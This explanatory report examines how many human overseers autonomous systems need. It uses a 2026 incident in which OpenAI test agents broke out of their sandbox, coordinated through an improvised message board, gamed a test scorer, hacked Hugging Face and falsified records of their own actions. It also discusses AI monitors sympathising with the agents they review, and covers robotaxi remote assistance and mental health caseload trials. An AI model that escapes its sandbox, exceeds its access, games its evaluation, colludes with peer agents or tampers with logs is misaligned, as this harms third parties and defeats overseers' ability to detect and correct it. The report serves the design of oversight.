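The volume of text is another reason. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each ran to 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one. Reading them all would take about 65 people a full year. The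 investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

### How OpenAI found out about the July attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

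OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes monitoring tools that raised alerts and on-call staff who investigated them, but it doesn't mention anyone whose job was to follow the test as it ran. OpenAI already used AI to monitor models' written reasoning, but mainly for internal coding and not for research tests like this one. METR's investigation can't settle who was watching, because it didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

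On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the test that were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board about a month earlier.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. The next day, an alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made several repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. At that point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. On 27 June, responders had already linked the board to the test, but that information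 hadn't reached these leaders.

Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's systems. OpenAI's staff connected this to Hugging Face a day later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they learned of the link when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and were told it had already done so.

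OpenAI's tools raised the alert 11 days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face had ended the attack six days before the alert, which concerned a different set of actions.

The law firm Katten's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) reports that no agent alerted a researcher and that the developer detected nothing until one of the targets began tracking the attack. This describes the attack itself fairly but omits the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better software might have helped between 8 and 19 July, when the agents were active without OpenAI's staff knowing. The software worked on 27 June, but people decided to let the agents continue.

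### Whether the monitor shares the agent's faults

Automated monitoring is also weaker when the monitor and the agent are closely related models, because whatever fools one is likely to fool the other. The triage calculation leaves this out. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, argues that the monitor and the agent are often the same model with different instructions, or two models trained on overlapping data. In ordinary network security, the attacker and the defender use systems that different people built for different purposes.

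The post argues this without citing an experiment, but the July attack provides some evidence for it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help their "peers". This result gives organisations reason to doubt that one agent in a group would report the others.

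These agents weren't acting as monitors, however, and all of them had already found an unauthorised way to communicate. A model told to look for misconduct may behave differently. METR's own investigation comes closer to testing that, because most of its AI reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that the reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

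In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer's account didn't make the deception clear. METR had a second AI reviewer check the case, and that reviewer suggested the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR has no specific evidence that either reviewer deliberately understated the deception, but it couldn't rule out that reviewers sometimes lied.

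The reviewers also made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR didn't compare GPT-5.6 Sol with an unrelated model, so nobody can tell how much of the sympathy came from shared training and how much from a general weakness in AI reviewers.

OpenAI reports a more favourable result. Its automatic review system uses another model to check risky actions before they happen. After the attack, OpenAI ran the system on a sample of the agents' records, and in preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Both results may be right, because a reviewer can recognise a dangerous command without judging whether the agent had a good excuse. OpenAI was also testing on an attack it already understood, and the next one may look different.

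The Futurium post also argues that monitoring gets worse with use. Every flag shows the agent, or the people adjusting it, what the monitor detects, so over time the agent learns to avoid detection. The number of flags then falls, which looks like progress. This can happen only if information about the flags affects the agent's later behaviour, for instance through training.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its models for cheating and that cheating became more common as training went on. But the agents in the July attack described their intentions openly in their written reasoning, even while trying to hide their actions from the scorer. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on that reasoning, and suspects this may be why the agents didn't disguise it. If so, a developer can slow models from learning to disguise their reasoning by not training on the text the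 monitor reads. OpenAI also plans to use more automated judgements of good behaviour as rewards, which could teach a model either to behave well or just to satisfy the judge.

### Varied monitors, samples and audits

An organisation can reduce the problem of shared faults by using monitors that make different mistakes. If the organisation with 30,000 agents adds a second monitor that also catches 90% of harmful actions, and the two monitors' misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. That is one harmful action about every three hours instead of three every hour. A copy of the first monitor would miss the same actions, so adding it would not reduce the number missed. However, independent monitors also raise different false alarms, which gives people more flags to review. If each monitor flags 0.1% of actions, the two together would produce almost 6,000 flags an hour, which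 would take about 300 reviewers instead of 150.

The second monitor can be a tool other than an AI model. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from tools that watched its computers and network. An agent's reasons can't bias such tools in its favor because the tools don't process them. At the insurer, a fixed rule that holds the third payment made to any bank account in a week would catch some fraud that a language model might wrongly classify as legitimate.

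A monitor also has to be out of the agents' reach. During the events of 19 July, OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios.

The record the monitor reads needs the same protection. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All of these cases were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both claims can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither organization explains the difference.

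People can also read a random sample of what the software lets through. Sampling single actions is unlikely to catch harm when harm is rare. If 3 of about 3 million unflagged actions were harmful, a team that read 10,000 of them would spend 500 hours and have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one.

Sampling whole agents works better when misconduct is widespread, as it was in July. METR reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of the total. A random sample of 20 agents would have had a 56% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 100 would have had a 98% chance. A reviewer would still have had to find the relevant passage in a very long transcript, but the agents used the board heavily and wrote about it with excitement, so a few people reading samples each day might well have noticed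 it.

The organisation can measure what the software misses by planting known harmful actions, as Anthropic did with its human testers. If the software catches 90 of 100, its true catch rate for actions of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The result applies only to the kinds of harm that the testers thought to plant, and few testers in June would have thought to plant a case of a thousand agents organising themselves through an internal service.

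Outside audits can look for faults that the organisation itself hasn't thought of. METR's investigation shows how useful such audits are and how much they depend on the organisation's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates to examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the final report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

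The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for later investigations, in which outside researchers would trace misconduct to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would help a company repair its monitoring but couldn't stop an attack in progress.

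### What changed after the attack

OpenAI plans to extend automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to every use of a model with access to tools. When the software finds something worrying, it should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

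The most important change is that staff must now pause a test unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June the on-call staff investigated, connected the activity to a test and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because the alert was not false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI has improved the software with hindsight, and METR didn't check the claim. The staff on 27 June had two weeks' warning, so the duty to pause probably matters more than the extra day.

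The plan describes procedures and response times but not how many people they require. The triage calculation allows a rough estimate. If 1% of the 3,000 flags an hour were severe, there would be 30 pages an hour. If each took half an hour, one team would need 15 people on duty, and three teams would need 45. The organisation would also be pausing experiments all day. A duty to pause is practical only if severe alerts are rare, which puts pressure on whoever decides what counts as severe. OpenAI intends to define severity levels, specify which teams must respond, and clarify who can order a pause or allow work to resume.

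Fast paging also doesn't help with events that the software fails to flag. On 18 June, before any of the alerts described above, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least six weeks later, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Responding within 30 minutes of the discovery would have made little difference. More monitoring software would not have shortened the delay between discovery and notice, because OpenAI already knew about the event by then.

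Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide how much monitoring would have been enough.

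## How many remote operators do driverless cars and drones need?

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi service, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, whereas the basic fan-out formula gave the insurer's monitor ten agents at most. Waymo needs so few assistants partly because nobody watches the cars continuously, and an assistant deals with a car only when the car sends a question.

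### Advising a car and driving it

Remote assistance and remote driving are different jobs. In an ambiguous situation, such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed, a Waymo car can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant gives advice, which the car's software can accept or reject, and the software does the driving throughout. In remote driving, a person somewhere else steers, brakes or accelerates.

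*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven US companies. Tesla told the office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo said it hasn't used remote driving. Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

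A remote assistant can move to another car as soon as she has answered a question, but a remote driver has to stay with one car until it can drive itself. Suppose each car drives for half an hour and then needs a 30-second answer. The fan-out formula gives 30/0.5 + 1 = 61 cars per assistant, provided no two cars ask at the same time. If each car instead needed five minutes of remote driving after each half-hour, one driver could serve 30/5 + 1 = 7 cars, while someone who drives a car for its whole journey can serve only one.

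Remote driving also depends more on a fast connection than remote assistance does. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 feet in that time. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. Such delays matter little when a stopped car is waiting for an answer, but no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe.

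Remote advice can still cause harm, although all seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed what she saw. Her workload could also have mattered, because a company that adds cars without adding assistants gives each assistant less time to look before answering.

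### What the disclosed ratios count

In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, disclosed that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars on the road, and that a car needed help every four to five miles. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, which quotes a CNBC report, adds that assistants answered more than 98% of requests within 3 seconds. Cruise's chief executive said that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time on average, according to Gizmodo.

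By these figures, an assistant was busy for 30% to 80% of her shift. The low estimate assumes 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time, and the high estimate assumes 20 cars that each needed it 4% of the time. If requests never overlapped, she could have served 25 to 50 cars. Cruise employed more assistants than that would require, and the spare capacity probably explains the 3-second answers.

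Waymo's 1:43 overstates any improvement on Cruise's ratio, because Cruise counted only cars on the road, while Waymo counted its whole fleet, including cars that were parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, and counting only those makes the ratio 1:23.

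The number of operators also depends on whether you count only those on duty or everyone employed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators", but 70 is the number on duty. If each post takes five employees, as at the insurer, Waymo employs about 350.

| What is counted | Ratio at Waymo |
|---|---|
| Assistants on duty to cars in the fleet | 1:43 |
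| Assistants on duty to cars on the road (assuming 15 miles per hour) | 1:23 |
| Assistants on the payroll to cars in the fleet (assuming five per post) | 1:9 |

None of these ratios shows how hard the assistants work. That also depends on how often the cars send requests for help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. If Waymo's cars sent requests as often as Cruise's did, each assistant would receive one about every 48 seconds. Presumably Waymo's cars send them less often, or most take only a few seconds to answer, but the company hasn't published data that would confirm either.

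Waymo's ratio also appears to leave out the staff who talk to passengers, the crews and tow trucks that fetch stranded cars, and the incident managers who are available around the clock. Waymo's 70 do include a US-based event response team that deals with collisions and emergency services. The California DMV's draft rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), use the broader term "remote operations support", which covers customer support and dispatching as well as assistance and driving. A company that planned its staffing from Waymo's 1:43 without counting these other jobs would hire too few people.

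Cruise's ratio is no longer in use. In October 2023, one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California then withdrew Cruise's permit, partly over claims that it had misrepresented the crash, and General Motors later ended the service. Nothing suggests that a shortage of remote assistants caused the crash, but an assistant who answers within 3 seconds is of little use when a car does the wrong thing sooner than that or doesn't request help.

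### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

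The trouble took hours to develop. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that some signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable difficulty during the first hours. At about 3 pm, it began returning some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number. Assistants fell behind, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for them. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

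Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is an average of about two stops per car, though some accounts reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining 60 or so, somebody had to go and move the car.

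The delays were serious for the emergency services. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blames the slow hotline answers on the same surge in requests. But if each call took ten minutes, all 31 would have taken only about five hours of work, and two or three people assigned only to the hotline that evening could probably have answered most of them promptly.

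A rough calculation shows why staffing for such a surge is expensive. Suppose 800 cars each ask one 30-second question every half-hour on an ordinary evening. That keeps about 13 assistants busy. In a blackout, suppose each car meets a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and asks about all of them:

800 × 0.5 / (2 + 0.5) = 160 assistants

If all 70 of Waymo's assistants worldwide did nothing but answer these questions, they could answer 140 a minute, and each car would still wait more than three minutes at every dark signal. If the cars asked at only one in eight, about 24 assistants would be enough. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a software change can remove the need for more than a hundred extra assistants.

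Waymo has since made a change of this kind and can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more information, so they send fewer questions to staff. An internal alert also warns staff when questions about failed signals suddenly increase. KQED reports that one Waymo manager told the city's supervisors the company could add assistants as demand rose, but another couldn't tell them how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

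Waymo could also have suspended its service earlier. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had problems. Waymo's staff told a city hearing that they wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both were reasons to let passengers finish their trips, but Waymo could have refused new bookings in the meantime. It took 55 minutes to suspend the service after requests surged, and an automatic rule might have saved most of that time.

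The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. An assistant who answers requests strictly in the order they arrive may work on a car that can't move until someone has helped the one in front of it.

### The rules on remote staff

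In late 2023, China's transport ministry limited how many driverless cars one person may handle, but most other rules specify what staff must be able to do or how quickly they must respond.

| Rule | Status | Limit on vehicles per person | People or bodies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, guidance on automated transport | Issued for trial use in 2023 | Three driverless taxis per remote safety officer | Remote safety officers, as a role |
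| California, 2026 regulations | Adopted on 28 April 2026, with some provisions phased in | None | Remote assistants, whom the company must identify to the state |
| Germany, autonomous driving law | In force since 2021 | None | A natural person as technical supervisor |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, with the main scheme planned for 2027 | None | Mainly licensed companies |
| US drones, Part 108 | Proposed in August 2025 | No general limit | An operations supervisor and flight coordinators |

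Under China's limit, Waymo would need 1,000 assistants on duty for its whole fleet, or about 530 if the limit covered only the 1,600 cars estimated to be on the road. In the blackout example, 800 cars would have 267 assistants, more than the 160 needed. But on an ordinary evening they would be busy only about 5% of the time, and boredom might make them lose track of the cars. The limit would make sense if the officers watched the cars continuously, but it is an expensive way to prepare for a rare surge.

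California regulates response time instead. Since 1 July 2026, a company must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever its driverless cars are on public roads, and the person who answers must know what is happening to the car. Officials can also order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company can meet these deadlines by hiring more people, improving its software or running fewer cars. If it misses a deadline, the state can now reduce its fleet or its hours of operation without withdrawing its whole permit.

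The deadline protects emergency crews more than other road users because it covers calls from officials but not the cars' requests for help. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited at junctions. After the blackout, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. This broader test would directly cover the response to a surge in requests, and an earthquake might also cut the connections the cars use to ask for help.

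California also requires remote drivers to hold a dedicated permit, but it dropped a plan to require one for remote assistants, who need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants may use a foreign licence, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), which matters to Waymo because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, but the state sets no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles.

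Companies must also report "immobilisations", including whether several of their cars got stuck at once. This should reveal some surges, but the definition covers only a car stopped in a traffic lane that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Most of the 1,593 stops in the blackout wouldn't count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The figures will therefore understate how long cars wait for an assistant, and long waits are the best sign that a company has too few assistants.

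Identifying remote staff to the state doesn't make any of them responsible for the fleet. Germany's technical supervisor has more authority over a particular car, since she can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but she need not watch it constantly. The UK puts the main duties on companies. One company is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for trips in which nobody aboard could take over.

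The US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 108 proposal covers drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. It makes an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation, while flight coordinators follow flights and intervene. These roles resemble the accountable owner and the monitor at the insurer. Separating them would let a company add flight coordinators as its fleet grew while keeping it clear who was in charge.

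US Senator Edward J. Markey is preparing a bill on remote assistance. Its listed subjects are the location of staff, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They don't include a cap on the number of cars per assistant. Legislators would have little basis for choosing a cap until companies disclose how often their cars request help.

### One commander and a hundred robots

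Military researchers have tried much higher ratios. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams sent mixed swarms of drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites. In the final exercise in 2021, one team's commander directed a swarm of more than 100 robots. He gave groups of robots a task, such as surveying a building, and software determined where each robot went.

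The robotics researcher Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload by combining five components, including mental and physical effort, and also collected his own ratings. The estimates often exceeded the threshold for overload, though he completed his missions. The trial shows that one person can direct 100 robots in the field, but not that he could do so comfortably or for an eight-hour shift every day. He was also a trained specialist, and he had a crew to look after the machines. Counting the crew, there were far fewer than 100 robots per person.

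OFFSET reached its ratio by letting one instruction cover many machines. The insurer can do the same when it changes a payment limit or suspends all 40 agents, but to check whether 40 garage invoices are genuine, someone has to read each invoice separately. A high ratio is therefore more plausible for giving orders than for reviewing results. A completed mission also doesn't show how much the commander noticed.

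### What carries over to software agents

A driverless car can usually stop and wait for help. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact with its assistants will often pull over, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. The blackout showed that cars have trouble doing this in the middle of a junction. A claims agent can often stop more easily, because it can hold a payment while a person looks at it. But an agent that stops halfway through a set of transfers may leave some customers paid twice and others not at all, so the insurer has to decide in advance where an agent can safely pause.

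The insurer can also copy Waymo's preparations for a surge. After a hailstorm, 40 agents may all ask about the same kind of damaged roof. An alert on the number of requests would warn the monitor before the queue grew long, and one new instruction might answer most of the questions. If it didn't, she could stop the agents from opening new claims until they finished the old ones. The insurer would also need someone free to take a bank's call about a suspicious payment, however many agents were waiting.

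The 1:43 ratio doesn't carry over to AI agents, because it relies on a car recognising when it needs help. An agent that accepts a forged invoice doesn't ask for help, so the person monitoring it isn't alerted. Other people also notice a car's mistakes quickly. When Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets, the city's dispatchers were on the phone that evening, but an insurer may not hear about a wrongly paid claim for months.

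## What happens when case managers and probation officers supervise fewer people?

A Waymo car sends a question when it is unsure, but a person slipping back into psychosis may not know that anything is wrong, and a person on probation who has started using drugs again has good reason to hide it. Case managers and probation officers therefore have much the same difficulty as the insurer's monitor, who has to find bad payments that no agent reports. Mental health researchers have also tested staffing ratios by randomly assigning patients to workers with large or small caseloads and following the patients for years.

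Most of these experiments concern case management. A case manager, usually a nurse or social worker, finds out what help a person needs, arranges it and checks that it arrives. The job dates from the 1960s, when mental hospitals began to discharge long-term patients who then needed help from several separate services.

### Two ways to organise a small caseload

Assertive community treatment (ACT) provides care outside hospital for people with severe mental illness, usually those who are repeatedly readmitted. Staff at a state hospital in Madison, Wisconsin, developed it in the early 1970s. Each service has a team, typically made up of a psychiatrist, nurses, social workers, and specialists in addiction and employment. Teams take on few clients for their size, with an average of about 15 per worker according to Ponka, Agbata and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of case management interventions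 for the homeless*, a review of 56 studies, though some teams have fewer.

Workers on an ACT team share one caseload instead of having their own clients, and every worker deals with every client. The team meets daily to go over the previous 24 hours, or the weekend, and to decide who will visit whom. Workers then go to clients' homes and workplaces, where they do most of the work themselves, from checking medication to helping with shopping and money. "Assertive" means they keep trying when a client doesn't answer the door. The team provides cover at all hours, so a client in crisis at night can reach someone from the team that discussed him the day before.

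Intensive case management also keeps caseloads small, but it usually assigns each client to one worker, who has fewer than 20 cases. The worker goes with clients to appointments and may be available for up to 12 hours a day, seven days a week. If the worker falls ill, clients lose the person who knows them best. The two models overlap, however. *Models of Care of Schizophrenia in the Community* (Gowda and Isaac, 2022) describes intensive case management provided by a mixed team, and the largest reviews count ACT as one form of it. Published results for "intensive case management" therefore often include ACT teams.

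### The UK700 trial

American studies suggested that intensive case management worked particularly well for the most severely ill patients when each worker had 10 to 15 of them. These studies prompted the British trial UK700, according to the trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Comparison of intensive and standard case management programmes for psychotic patients*.

Between 1994 and 1996, the researchers recruited 708 patients from four inner-city services, three in London and one in Manchester. All had a psychotic illness and had been in psychiatric hospital at least twice. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a case manager with either 10 to 15 patients or 30 to 35 for two years.

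| Average per patient | Caseload of 10–15 | Caseload of 30–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between face-to-face contacts | 9 days | 21 days |
| Length of a face-to-face contact | 41 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Recorded staff time over two years | 89 hours | 36 hours |
| Days in psychiatric hospital over two years | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| Cost of case management over two years | £3,089 | £1,259 |
| Total cost of care over two years | £24,553 | £22,704 |

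The first two rows cover only the London services. Patients whose workers had small caseloads received more than twice as much attention but spent the same time in hospital. The two groups didn't differ significantly in symptoms, quality of life, social disability or satisfaction. Case management cost £1,830 more for each patient in the intensive group, and total care cost £1,849 more, so the extra visits saved almost nothing elsewhere.

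Critics of earlier trials with disappointing results had suggested that the "intensive" workers never did anything different. To test this, *Effects of case-load size on the process of care* (Burns, Fiander and colleagues, 2000) had staff in London record every patient contact and every substantial phone call or meeting about a patient, a total of 39,025 events for 545 patients. Contact more than doubled in the intensive group, but its content changed much less. In both groups, about 77% of face-to-face contacts took place outside clinics and offices. The main purpose was to treat or assess the illness itself in 42% of contacts in the intensive group and 44% in the standard group. Workers with fewer patients spent a somewhat larger share of their visits on jobs, leisure and money, and a smaller share on medication.

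So the workers mostly did more of what they were already doing. Burns and colleagues suggest that better outcomes may require more attention to evidence-based treatments. They also point out that standard care in Britain was already good at reaching people at home, whereas some of the early American and Australian trials compared ACT with office-based services. A programme may therefore show an improvement over a weak service but not over a stronger one.

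The caseload was also a poor guide to how much contact patients received. One London service, St George's, gave each intensive worker 12 patients, while the other two gave each worker 15. Patients at St George's received about twice as much contact, with 6.7 recorded events a month against 3.2 and 3.1, when the difference in caseload alone would have given them only 25% more. St George's had a target of two contacts a week with each patient, which seems to have mattered more than the smaller caseload.

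St George's also provided a test of whether busy workers give priority to the patients who need them most. Its standard patients were spread among the ordinary caseloads of community workers, who could in principle have seen the most disabled patients as often as an intensive worker would. Burns and colleagues found that the community workers did not see these patients that often.

UK700 doesn't rule out a benefit from smaller caseloads. The margin of error on the main result runs from about 17 fewer days in hospital to 18 more, and 17 days would be nearly a quarter of the total. *Exposure to case management*, a later paper on UK700, also reports that some patients received little of the intensive service because they were in hospital or prison for much of the trial. That would hide some of the benefit to patients who did receive it, although real services have such patients too.

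Some groups of patients may have benefited. One later analysis reported a benefit for patients of borderline intelligence. *Efficacy of Community Treatments for Schizophrenia and Other Psychotic Disorders* (Armijo, Méndez and colleagues, 2013) cites another analysis, which excluded patients involved with the courts, in which the intensive group spent 30 days in hospital, compared with 60 for the standard group. Researchers who divide up a trial after a negative result will often find some group that did better by chance, so these findings justify a new trial more than they justify hiring.

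Hospital days are also only one measure. *Reducing violence in severe mental illness* (Walsh, Gilvarry and colleagues, 2001) tested whether smaller caseloads reduce violence among the same 708 patients, an outcome closer to the harm that supervision should prevent. Armijo and colleagues found no significant difference in violent or suicidal behaviour across the trials of intensive case management they reviewed.

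### When smaller caseloads reduced time in hospital

Other trials had better results. *Intensive Case Management for Severe Mental Illness* (Dieterich, Irving and colleagues, 2017) summarises a review of 40 randomised trials with 7,524 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. Intensive case management reduced time in hospital by 0.86 days a month, or about ten days a year, compared with standard community care. Compared with case management at caseloads above 20, the reduction was 0.08 days a month, or about one day a year, which is well within the margin of error.

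The second comparison is closer to what most managers want to know, because it shows the effect of reducing an existing worker's caseload. Together, the two results suggest that having a case manager matters more than how many other patients she has. But that conclusion is indirect, because the trials took place in different services and periods, and Dieterich and colleagues know of no review that compares ordinary case management with standard care.

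Smaller caseloads did seem to keep people in contact. Patients in intensive programmes were about 30% less likely to drop out early, in both comparisons. Dieterich and colleagues rate this evidence as low quality, and most of the trials had a high risk of reporting only selected results. The reviewers also couldn't use much of the data on quality of life and satisfaction because the trials used so many different scales, according to *Intensive case management*, Cochrane's page on the review.

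Results varied between trials partly because some patients had been spending more time in hospital than others, and so had more days to save. Dieterich and colleagues used meta-regression, which compares trials to see which features go with larger effects. For every extra day a month that a trial's patients had been spending in hospital beforehand, intensive case management reduced their time there by about another 0.2 days a month. A programme for people who spend four days a month in hospital would therefore save about seven more days per person each year than one for people who spend one day.

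An earlier meta-regression of 29 trials, *Use of intensive case management to reduce time in hospital* (*BMJ*, 2007), tested whether staffing or organisation explained the differences. Teams that organised their work as ACT prescribes were more likely to reduce time in hospital, but teams that followed its recommended staffing levels were not. The researchers concluded that how a team works matters more than the details of its staffing.

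The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The link with organisation weakened when the researchers varied their methods. In the Cochrane analysis, it was no longer significant once the calculation included earlier hospital use, which still had an effect. Perhaps well-organised ACT teams worked in places where patients were in hospital more often. Intensive programmes also have small caseloads almost by definition, so comparing them with each other is unlikely to show the effect of a large change in staffing.

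### What the workers did with the time

In OPUS, a Danish programme for people in the early stages of psychosis, case managers had at most 12 patients each, according to *The effect of duration of untreated psychosis and treatment delay*. The teams combined assertive community treatment (ACT) with family sessions and social skills training. Armijo and colleagues report that OPUS reduced days in hospital by 22% and also reduced symptoms over its two years. The improvement in symptoms had gone by the five-year follow-up. The trial can't separate the effect of the caseload from that of the added treatments.

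A London service called COAST offered a similar mix of talking therapy, family work and practical help, with staff available 24 hours a day. Its researchers compared it with a service whose workers had 35 patients each. Patients in both services improved, and COAST had no significant advantage. Armijo and colleagues suggest that many of COAST's patients were already fairly stable and may not have needed so much specialist help.

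But choosing patients with greater needs doesn't guarantee a benefit. Another trial in the same review tested intensive case management on the 10% of psychiatric patients whom hospitals admitted most often. Workers made four times as many contacts, but there was no significant difference in the other clinical outcomes. Armijo and colleagues think including very severe cases may explain such results, which is almost the opposite of the Cochrane finding about earlier hospital use. Both could be right if a case manager helps most when patients return to hospital for reasons she can affect, such as missed medication, and helps little when their illness doesn't respond to anything she can offer.

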